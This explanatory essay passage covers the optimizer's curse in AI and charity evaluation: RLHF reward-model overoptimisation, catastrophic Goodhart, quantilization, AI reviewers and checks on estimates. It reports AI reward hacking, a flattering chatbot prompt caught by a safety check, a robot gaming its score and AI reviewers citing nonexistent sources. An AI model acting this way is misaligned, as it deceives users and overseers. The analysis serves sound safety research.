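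Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found a worse pattern when they optimised answers against one reward model and judged the results with a second, "gold" model that stood in for people. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the first model's score kept rising as optimisation increased, but the gold score peaked and then fell. Since the gold model was only a stand-in, the experiment doesn't directly show how far people's opinion of the answers would have fallen.

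A simple example produces the same shape. Suppose the reward model scores ordinary answers exactly, and their values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that causes the reward model to give it a score of 10, although such answers are worth 0 on average.

| Number of answers | Average score of the pick | Average true value of the pick |
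|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0002 |

The true value of the chosen answer peaks when the planner searches about 150 answers. Beyond that, the search mostly finds flawed answers, and with 10,000 candidates the planner does no better than if it took the first answer. If flawed answers were worth −3 instead of 0, it would do much worse. A planner that had information about the flaw could reject every answer scored 10, but one that relies on its reward model ranks those answers highest.

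### Why a penalty for leaving the base model can fail

RLHF usually includes a safeguard. Training starts from a *base model*, and the reward model should be most reliable on the kind of answers that the base model writes. The system therefore maximises

average score − β × D

where β sets the strength of the penalty and D, the *KL divergence*, measures how far the new model has moved from the base model. If the new model gives an answer with probability P and the base model gives it with probability Q, then D is the average of ln(P/Q) over the new model's answers.

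Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can completely fail to control errors in the score if those errors have a heavy tail under the base model. They treat the score as the true value plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

The proof constructs a model that makes rare, large errors more common. For a large threshold t, the model gives answers with errors above t a total probability of 10/t. Each of these answers adds at least t to the score, so together they raise the average by at least about 10. The table shows the resulting KL divergence for three error distributions: a power law with tail index 2 and minimum 1, an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a bell curve with standard deviation 1.

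| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | Power law | Exponential | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 | 50,000 |

The penalty for making errors above a threshold slightly more common grows quickly with the threshold if errors follow a bell curve, but shrinks toward zero if they follow a power law, because extreme errors are then already common enough that a slight increase adds little penalty. Under a power law, the average score can therefore rise by any amount with almost no penalty.

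The new model still behaves like the base model in nearly every answer. If true values have a light tail, the rare exceptions can't be good enough to raise the average true value much above the base model's. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the score becomes arbitrarily high with no improvement in true value.

They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit if the errors are independent of true values, both have light tails, and true values have no upper limit. For a penalty of strength β, the best possible model multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(score/β) and rescales. Since the score is the sum of true value and error, this factor equals exp(true value/β) × exp(error/β). When the two parts are independent, true values shift exactly as they would if the score had no error.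 If true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, their average rises by s²/β.

Kwa and colleagues get similar results without a KL penalty, for a planner that picks at random among candidates above a high score threshold. For two independent power laws, their conditions for failure require the tail index of true values to exceed that of the errors by more than 1. A difference of 1 is also the boundary at which the posterior mean stops growing with the estimate.

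Training will not necessarily find the catastrophic solution. Other models may score just as well while producing better answers, and a handful of enormous scores should be easy to notice in the training records. Capping the score rules out the failure altogether, but it can also remove the incentive to account for extreme outcomes that matter. Financial returns, for example, have heavy tails, so a capped reward would give a trading program no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

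### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 random strings of text, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 passages written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random text roughly followed a bell curve, as did the larger model's scores on the chat model's text. The shape of the larger model's scores on random text was ambiguous.

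They then searched directly for text that the larger model would score too highly. The best result scored 2.24, while the chat model's text averaged 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing that text 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of more than 13. The power-law exploit in the table raises the score hundreds of times as much, with a KL divergence of 0.6.

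This is decent evidence against heavy-tailed errors in those two models, but it is indirect, because the tests measured scores and not errors. A score can have a light tail when its errors don't. Suppose an answer gives instructions that would cause a disaster, and the reward model gives it an ordinary score. The error is then as large as the disaster. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest that this may be common. If a measure stays within a normal range while real outcomes have a heavy tail of terrible cases, the errors have the same heavy tail.

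The light-tailed scores also make the fall that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed hard to explain, since light tails and independent errors should have prevented it. Their reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the ones tested here. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors depended on true value, so that the answers the reward model most overrated were also unusually bad.

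### When true values have heavy tails or depend on the errors

Catastrophic Goodhart assumes that true values have a light tail, but the true values of the plans considered here may have a heavy one. If so, a model could use the same low-penalty method to produce a few extremely good answers. The penalty would then do little to limit either this change or one that exploits errors in the estimates, and the result would depend on which extreme answers training happened to find.

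When true values and errors follow independent power laws, the effect of choosing higher-scoring plans depends on the relative weight of their tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation between score and true value among the highest scorers. If true values have the heavier tail, this correlation approaches 1 as the planner becomes more selective. If errors have the heavier tail, they say the correlation becomes negative, but their formula gives a negative correlation only when the tail indexes differ by more than 1. When the difference is smaller, a higher score still tends to mean a higher true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise finds that optimisation stays useful when true values have the heavier tail.

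A high overall correlation between estimated and true values gives little protection against choosing overestimated plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that when true values have an upper limit and errors follow a power law, a correlation of 0.99 may not justify selecting fewer than the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

In their simulation of a recommendation system, users' stated preferences drift toward whatever the system has already shown them, and the test used to choose a version of the system underestimates this drift. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction across 100,000 versions, but the version with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986. The best version available had a true score of 56,539.

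Dependence between value and error can make selection harmful even without heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, derive how the average true value of the top scorers grows with the score when both follow bell curves. Each extra point of score adds about

(s² + k) / (s² + e² + 2k)

points of true value, where s and e are the standard deviations of true values and errors, and k is the covariance between them. They cover only the case where s is larger than e, in which this fraction is always positive. But the expected true value at a given score follows the same formula when errors are larger, and the fraction can then be negative. With s = 1, e = 3 and a correlation of −0.5 between value and error, it is −0.07, so a higher score means a slightly worse answer. This could explain a falling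 gold score without any heavy tails.

Heavy-tailed errors are even more damaging when they are largest for the worst options. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, true value falls to its minimum as selection gets stronger, rather than returning to the average. They don't analyse the case where true values are heavy-tailed and also depend on the errors, which may be the most realistic one for ambitious plans.

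### Adding more judges

A planner can score each candidate with several models and average the results. Averaging helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, as Arbuzov (2026) shows with a calculation in *Decision System Engineering*. Suppose a system picks the highest-scoring of 20 equally good candidates. Each model has a lasting bias toward or against each candidate, with a standard deviation of 0.5, plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1.

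| Judges | Correlation between their biases | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.09 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.07 |
| Unlimited | 0.9 | 0.89 |

These results come from a model, not measurements, but AI models trained on similar data probably share many biases. We can't tell how many from the judges' agreement, because judges also agree when they share a mistake. Arbuzov recommends testing the judges repeatedly on cases with known answers, which separates shared bias from real quality and from random error that changes with each test.

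### A chain of selected gains

*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI planner whose developers corrected its results for the optimizer's curse. The planner, also called SAGE, is a team of AI agents that studies a chatbot's failures and rewrites its prompt, the standing instructions that guide its behaviour. The company Slingshot AI used it to improve Ash, a mental health chatbot.

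In each of eight cycles, the company tested one to three new prompts against the current one for about 48 hours. It adopted the prompt with the largest increase in the share of users who returned the next day, if that prompt passed separate safety checks. Seven cycles produced a winner. The seven measured gains compound to a total improvement of 29.4%, but each winning prompt won partly by luck.

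Zhu and colleagues therefore fitted a prior to all 19 prompts they had tested, including the losers. The average prompt improved the return rate by 1.02%, and true effects had a standard deviation of 1.88 percentage points. The measurements had an average standard error of 3.05 points, so the noise was larger than the real differences. The table shows how the usual shrinkage formula changes the estimates for three of the winners.

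| Cycle | Measured gain | Standard error (points) | Weight w | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.91% | 5.00 | 0.12 | 1.63% |
| 5 | 5.12% | 2.43 | 0.37 | 2.56% |
| 8 | 6.53% | 3.07 | 0.27 | 2.53% |

The correction lowers the total gain from 29.4% to 13.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.4% to 22.7%. A simulation of the selection process gives a similar total of 11.1%. The app's overall return rate rose by 13.7% over the same period, but the app was also changing in other ways, so Zhu and colleagues don't count this as confirmation.

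The correction is clearly an improvement, but the adjusted total of 13.2% depends heavily on the prior mean of 1.02%. Seven changes worth 1.02% each would together produce a gain of 7.4%. The prior mean has a standard error of about 0.8 points because it was estimated from only 19 roughly measured prompts. If it were zero, the adjusted total would be about 7.6%. The published interval is too narrow because it treats the prior as known.

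Shrinkage also can't correct for choosing the wrong target. In the fourth cycle, one candidate had an acceptable effect on the return rate, but 13.8% of its messages told users what they wanted to hear, compared with 2.7% for the current prompt. A safety check excluded it. Measuring the return rate more precisely would not have exposed this problem, because people may return more often to a chatbot that flatters them.

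### How an AI planner differs from a charity evaluator

An AI planner usually has far more options than someone choosing among charities. As with charities, the number of options alone doesn't change the right discount for a given score, but a longer search reaches scores at which nobody has checked the estimator. Suppose a flaw in the estimator affects one option in 10,000. A test on 1,000 random options has less than a 10% chance of including an affected one, while a search through 100,000 will almost certainly find some.

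An AI planner can also steer toward errors in its value estimates. A charity evaluator mostly assesses programmes that other people designed for other reasons, whereas training changes a language model to raise its score. This should increase the discount if the search multiplies mistaken high scores more than genuine ones. In the example at the start, four in ten scores of 300 were genuine. Suppose a search makes the genuine plans 10 times as common and the mistaken ones 100 times as common. Then only about 6% of the scores of 300 are genuine, the posterior mean is about 20, and the discount rises from 60% to 93%. If the search made both kinds more common by the same factor, the discount would stay at 60%.

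An error rate measured on ordinary candidates is therefore a poor guide to the error rate among candidates that a strong search produces. The planner needs to re-estimate this rate after every round of optimisation, preferably using a check that the search has not been able to exploit.

Many AI planners score every option with the same network, so the estimates share errors. These errors distort the ranking only when they inflate one family of plans but not the rest, and a search can then fill the top of the list with plans from that family. When this happens, the planner should discount the whole family, because switching from the first plan to the second gains little if the same error inflates both.

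Easy access to feedback is the one difference that often favours the AI planner. A program that learns a game can play its chosen strategy in thousands of new games, and the average result is an estimate of the strategy's value that selection hasn't inflated. For this reason, Thrun and Schwartz recommended learning more from actual rewards and less from estimated ones. After enough new trials, the discount on the new average can be close to zero, but only for what the trials measure. Slingshot AI could learn within two days whether users came back, but learning whether their mental health had improved would have taken much longer.

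## Rules for choosing, and when to check first

Most planners can't get feedback as quickly as Slingshot AI did, so they have to choose using the estimates they already have, or spend time or money checking some of them first. A planner who knows the prior and the error rate can calculate posterior means. Planners who don't can use one of several simpler rules.

Suppose a funder has a shortlist of ten plans, with estimated values of 400, 300, 20, 12, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2. The plan estimated at 300 is worth 300, but the plan estimated at 400 is worth only 4, because someone inflated its estimate 100-fold. The other eight estimates are accurate. The funder can't tell which outlier is false, but the odds are the same as in the earlier blunder example, where 9% of scores above 100 are real and the rest are 100 times too high.

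The table shows what each rule achieves with this shortlist and what it would achieve on average over many shortlists with the same ten estimates.

| Rule | Plan chosen (by its estimate) | True value in this case | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 400 | 4 | 40 |
| Highest posterior mean | 400 | 4 | 40 |
| Highest 20th percentile | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Count any estimate above 100 as 100 | 400 or 300, at random | 152 | 35 |
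| Reject any estimate above 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Random choice from the top half | One of the top five | 69 | 22 |
| Equal split among the top three | 400, 300 and 20 | 108 | 30 |

The two columns differ because half of the outliers are real in this case, compared with 9% on average. Choosing the highest posterior mean does worst here and best on average, so a planner shouldn't judge a rule by one lucky or unlucky choice. Choosing by the 20th percentile and rejecting everything above 100 both discard the real outlier. These two rules get 20 instead of 300 in this case, and on average they give up about half of the value the funder could have had.

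### What each rule needs and gives up

The posterior mean requires a prior and an error rate, and a mistake in either can change the choice. In this example, the funder should switch to the safe plan, worth 20, if more than about 2.3% of estimates contain a 100-fold blunder. If the true rate is 10%, a funder who still picks the plan estimated at 400 gets about 8 on average, 12 less than the safe plan. If the true rate is 0.1%, a funder who picks the safe plan loses about 182 on average. But outliers are 50 times as common at the higher rate, so the small losses would add up to more than the large ones, and the larger loss doesn't justify gambling on outliers.

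Ranking plans by a low percentile, as Haber proposed to GiveWell, requires a range of possible values for each plan. It protects a funder who would be badly hurt by a disappointing result. But ranking by the 20th percentile ignores the best 80% of cases, and it can fail to protect against blunders. If the funder simulates only ordinary twofold errors, the rule picks the false outlier, whose 20th percentile is 223, over the other, whose 20th percentile is 167.

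To set a cap, an analyst only has to judge the highest believable value. A cap keeps one absurd estimate from dominating a total, but it also hides real differences above the cap, and it doesn't stop a false outlier from beating every ordinary plan. Caps work better on inputs, because analysts often know what input values are possible. Salisbury says that GiveWell uses "plausibility caps" when it adjusts the measured effects of treatments. When an input exceeds its cap, the analyst should also look for a mistake, which may have affected other inputs too.

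Splitting the money needs even less information. Funding both outliers equally raises the chance that at least one funded outlier is real from 9% to 17%. If a plan's value is proportional to its funding, splitting can't beat giving everything to the plan with the highest posterior mean on average, but it can if returns diminish. For example, if the first half of a plan's funding does twice as much good as the second half, giving everything to the plan estimated at 400 achieves about 40 on average, while splitting between the two outliers achieves about 46.

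### Choosing at random from the top

*Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed for AI systems, is a more careful version of random choice. The planner starts from a *base distribution* of plans, such as those people would ordinarily choose, and ranks them by estimated value. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each plan by how common it is in the base distribution. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the aim is to benefit from the ranking while avoiding the strange plans a maximiser might find.

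The method limits harm that the estimates leave out. A plan that makes up a share D of the base distribution is chosen with a probability of at most D/q. If no plan has a negative hidden cost, then

expected hidden cost ≤ (average hidden cost in the base distribution) / q

Suppose one ordinary plan in 1,000 does hidden damage of 1,000, so a random ordinary plan does damage of 1 on average. A planner who chooses at random from the top 10% by estimated value can expect damage of at most 10. A maximiser will do damage of 1,000 every time if the harmful plan has the highest estimate. Taylor proved that no method with the same limit on expected damage has a higher estimated value than choosing at random from the top 10%.

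The same limit applies to good plans. If a plan worth 300 makes up 1 in 1,000 of the base distribution, the planner chooses it at most 1% of the time, so it adds at most 3 to the average result. Quantilization therefore gives up most of the value of a rare, excellent plan, even when the estimate is correct.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that the guarantee requires an upper limit on how much better a plan can be than its estimate. Without this limit, a few plans with huge hidden benefits could offset many harmful ones, giving the base distribution a low average hidden cost even though the planner might choose one of the harmful plans. MIRI adds that the result depends strongly on the base distribution and that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One difficulty with repetition is that the limits multiply. If the planner chooses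 each of five steps from the top 10%, a harmful sequence can become 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

Carey tested the method in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, and a program trained to maximise that score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three tasks. A quantilizer choosing from the top 1% also did much better than simple imitation of human players in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. These results support quantilization as a defence against a badly flawed score, but they are weak evidence that ranking the plans adds anything to copying what people already do.

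### What a check is worth

It may be better to check the outliers before choosing. In the example, a decisive check shows that the estimate of 400 is a blunder, and another confirms the estimate of 300, so the funder chooses that plan and gets 300. Over many such shortlists, checking both outliers first raises the average value obtained from 40 to 77, not counting the cost of the checks.

The gain is larger when there are more outliers to check. If 9% are real, it takes 1/0.09, or about 11, checks on average to find one. Suppose the real ones are worth 300 on average, and a funder who runs out of checks picks an unchecked outlier worth 30. With up to k checks, the average result is

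300 − 270 × 0.91^k

| Checks available | Chance of finding a real outlier | Average value of the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30 |
| 1 | 9% | 54 |
| 5 | 38% | 132 |
| 10 | 61% | 195 |
| 20 | 85% | 259 |
| 50 | 99% | 298 |

Until the funder finds a real outlier, each further check has a 9% chance of raising the value from 30 to 300, an expected gain of about 24. Another check is worthwhile if it costs less than that, in the same units as the plans' value. A run of failures doesn't change this if the funder is sure of the 9%. A funder who isn't sure should treat the failures as evidence that fewer outliers are real, and at some point stop checking.

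This makes even expensive checks worthwhile. Suppose a funder has $10 million, and the values above are per $1 million spent. Giving it all to an unchecked outlier achieves 300 on average. Spending $4 million on one decisive check leaves $6 million for grants, which achieve about 54 per million, or about 326 in total. The check is worthwhile if it costs less than about $4.5 million.

Funders do pay for information on this scale. GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* reports 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million in total, made mainly to improve later funding decisions. One paid for a large randomised trial in Bauchi, Nigeria, of door-to-door delivery of rehydration salts for children with diarrhoea. The 3,000 distributors reached about 80% of households with young children, and use of the salts rose. GiveWell is now considering whether to fund the programme at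 scale. Another paid for a household survey of how much fortified flour people eat in six Indian cities, which helped GiveWell decide to renew its support for Fortify Health.

Few checks are decisive. The next table shows what the funder should believe about a plan that scores 300 and passes a check that never rejects real plans but catches only some false ones.

| Share of false outliers that the check catches | Chance that a plan that passes is real | Posterior mean |
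|---|---|---|
| No check | 9% | 30 |
| 60% | 20% | 62 |
| 90% | 50% | 151 |
| 99% | 91% | 273 |

A second check that catches 60% of the false outliers raises the chance to 38%, but only if it is independent of the first.

### Many cheap tests or a few precise ones

A planner with a fixed testing budget also has to decide how to divide it. Azevedo and colleagues showed that many small tests do better than a few large ones when true values have a tail index below 3. A rough calculation shows why the boundary is 3.

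Suppose the planner would reject a plan without a test. A test on n people has an error proportional to 1/√n, so it reliably detects only effects larger than some threshold t that is also proportional to 1/√n. If true values have a tail index of a, the total value of effects above t is proportional to t^(1 − a). The value that a small test captures is therefore roughly proportional to

n^((a − 1)/2)

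If a is below 3, the exponent is below 1, and each extra person adds less value than the one before. When a is 1.5, cutting a test to a sixteenth of its size only halves its value, so sixteen small tests yield eight times as much value as one large test. When a is 4, the tails are light enough that a small test is unlikely to change the decision. Each of the sixteen then yields 1/64 as much value as the large test, and together they yield a quarter as much.

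The rule for lighter tails applies only when the total budget is small. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) shows that when true values follow a bell curve, one test size gives the highest return per person. If the budget is too small for a test of that size, the planner should spend all of it on a single test. If it covers many, the planner should run as many tests of that size as possible and make them larger only after running out of ideas.

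Suppose plans are worth −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. By that formula, the most efficient test has an error with a standard deviation of about 1. Ten tests of that size gain about 3.5 times as much as one test ten times as large.

Sudijono and colleagues applied this to experiments at Netflix, where each test typically involves several million users. They found that, with 250 million users available and no other costs, the company should run several orders of magnitude more tests than it does. They also found that adopting only statistically significant improvements can lose nearly 80% of the possible gains. Requiring significance makes sense if adopting a change is expensive. For one group of experiments, each change would have to cost about as much as a year's work by several engineers.

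The calculation assumes there are plenty of untested ideas as good as the current ones, and that each test has a low fixed cost. Neither is usually true of a trial in rural Nigeria, where hiring and training staff may cost almost as much for 1,000 households as for 5,000. Small tests also won't help if the main problem is a bias that affects large and small tests equally.

Charity evaluators can still use cheap tests to decide where to use expensive ones. Suppose a decisive check costs 10, and a quick one costs 1 and catches 80% of false outliers. A funder who uses only decisive checks spends about 111 for each real outlier found. Starting with the quick check lowers this to about 41. If the quick check also wrongly rejects a fifth of the real outliers, the cost rises to about 49.

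### Ways to check an estimate

The easiest check is often to compare an estimate's implied total with a known one, which is how GiveWell first saw that the DCP2 deworming estimate had to be wrong. The same check works on Salisbury's bednet model, whose inputs imply that malaria would kill about 790 of the 65,838 children over two years without nets, and that nets prevent about 400 of those deaths. If a mistake elsewhere in the spreadsheet raised the estimate of deaths prevented to 4,000, the analyst would know it was impossible before finding the mistake. But the check would barely catch an error that doubled the estimate to 800, and it could miss a smaller one.

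It also helps to find which input affects the result most. An analyst can change one input at a time from a low value to a high one and see how far the result moves. The table shows these changes, with Salisbury's 25th and 75th percentiles as the low and high values.

| Input | 25th to 75th percentile | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria death rate among young children | 0.3% to 0.9% | 3.0 |
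| Reduction because other funders might have paid | 58% to 14% | 2.0 |
| Cost per child reached | $30 to $18 | 1.7 |
| Years of protection | 1.5 to 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Share of malaria deaths prevented | 45% to 58% | 1.3 |

Trials have studied the effect of nets on deaths more than any other input, but it matters least here. An analyst with one day to work on the model should spend it on the death rate. But this method can miss a blunder, because the analyst chooses the range and may be confident in a wrong input.

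Recomputing the estimate from different sources can catch that kind of mistake, but only if the sources are independent. To check the cost of delivering nets, GiveWell compares the Against Malaria Foundation's reported costs with those of the Global Fund, a large international health funder, and with a separate study by the charity Malaria Consortium. When a charity's figures for vitamin A seem implausibly low, GiveWell uses averages from several countries instead.

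Some errors are only visible in the field. Independent surveys of the chlorine dispensers found about a third of the expected users, which checking the spreadsheet would not have revealed. GiveWell is now paying for blood tests in Burkina Faso to see whether children take the second and third doses of a malaria drug at home, instead of relying on what caregivers report. Its researchers accompanied survey staff in Uganda and Nigeria and found that long days and time pressure made staff more likely to skip hard-to-reach households, which may be the same ones that programmes miss. GiveWell's new survey guidelines include GPS tracking and return visits to a random sample of households.

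The strongest check is to measure the final result directly, as researchers did for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It is also the slowest and is rarely possible before the first grant. GiveWell is looking for ways to detect whether deaths or vaccine-preventable diseases fall in northern Nigeria, where it supports vaccination.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models could greatly reduce the staff time that some of these checks take. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how GiveWell asked several models to criticise its research in six areas, including bednets, malaria vaccines and water treatment. A model summarised the academic literature, generated 20 to 30 possible criticisms and selected about 15 that seemed new and important. Each report took about 75 minutes of staff time, mostly spent reading the results.

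About 85% of the criticisms were unlikely to matter or rested on misunderstandings. Across the six areas, researchers found 17 worth pursuing, 6 of which were new to them. One of the new ones concerned treatment for malnourished children. Programmes weigh children when they join, usually when they are at their worst, so some would gain weight even without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate of the effect.

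The models were poor at checking facts. One supported a reasonable concern about water treatment by citing focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that don't exist. They also gave unfounded estimates of how much each problem would change cost-effectiveness and handled GiveWell's complex spreadsheets poorly. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30% of the criticisms were relevant. In August 2026, it said that an AI model it had trained, working with human oversight, could catch errors in its cost-effectiveness models that staff previously had to find through tedious review. GiveWell has had less success with broader criticism of its research and hasn't said what share of errors the trained model finds.

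In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported in a sample of 60 papers, or 83%. When the researchers planted 90 errors in their own papers, GPT-5 found 60% of them. One of the real mistakes, which peer review had missed, overstated the size of a dataset 100-fold, giving it as 30 million items instead of about 0.3 million.

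How people use a model matters as much as the model. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether AI could find 29 known errors in mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them in response to a single request. A system that used the same model to examine each part of a paper separately, then combined and checked the results, found 90%. This supports the argument in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, a reply to GiveWell, that GiveWell's disappointing results came from asking one model to do everything in one pass.

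Simply repeating the request is less useful. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that reports ten problems each time and has a 10% chance of finding the critical one. After ten attempts, a person has to read roughly 100 reported problems to find perhaps one that matters. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested AI checkers on mathematics papers that their authors later corrected. Even with eight attempts, the checkers missed about 40% of the known errors and reported several problems per paper that matched no known error.

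A planner can't assume that reviews will catch blunders in cost-effectiveness estimates at these rates. Reviewing a spreadsheet differs from reviewing a paper, and a 100-fold error contradicts more of what a reviewer knows than a wrong sign in a proof does. Newer models may also do better. But if a review catches between 60% and 90% of false outliers, a plan with a score of 300 that passes is only 20% to 50% likely to be real. That is a large improvement for an hour or two of work, but the remaining doubt is good reason for a more thorough check. Because reviewers also raise false alarms, the planner should investigate a reported error before rejecting the plan over it.

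### Plans that could do harm

So far, a false outlier has cost the funder only the chance to do something better. Some plans would do serious harm if their estimates were wrong. Suppose the plan at 400 has its usual 9% chance of being real but would otherwise cause a loss of L, and the alternative is the plan worth 20. Choosing the outlier unchecked is better on average only if

0.09 × 400 − 0.91 × L > 20

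which requires L to be below about 18. A possible loss much smaller than the promised gain is enough to rule the plan out.

Checking can still be worthwhile. With a decisive check, the funder gets 400 if the plan is real and 20 from the safe plan if it isn't, for an average of 54. If a false plan would be harmless, the check adds about 14. If a false plan would lose more than 18, the check adds 34, because without it the funder would have to choose the safe plan.

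The larger the loss L, the more reliable the check must be. If L is 100, a check that catches about 70% of false plans is enough to justify going ahead with a plan that passes. If L is 20,000, the check must let through fewer than about one false plan in 500. None of the AI reviewers above comes close to that, so a favourable review from one of them would not be enough to approve a plan with a potential loss that large.

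With an irreversible plan, the funder also loses a cheap way to learn whether it works. If a plan is easy to stop, the funder can first try it with a tenth of the money. If false plans are again harmless and this pilot shows clearly whether the plan works, the funder gets about 53 on average, compared with 40 from committing everything at once. A pilot doesn't protect the funder in this way when the smallest trial can cause the whole loss, as releasing a new species into the wild might.

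If a plan can't be undone and decisive evidence will arrive in a year, the funder should wait unless the delay would destroy more than about a quarter of the value of both plans. That holds even if a false outlier would do no harm. If a false outlier could do lasting damage and no evidence is coming, the funder should take the plan worth 20.
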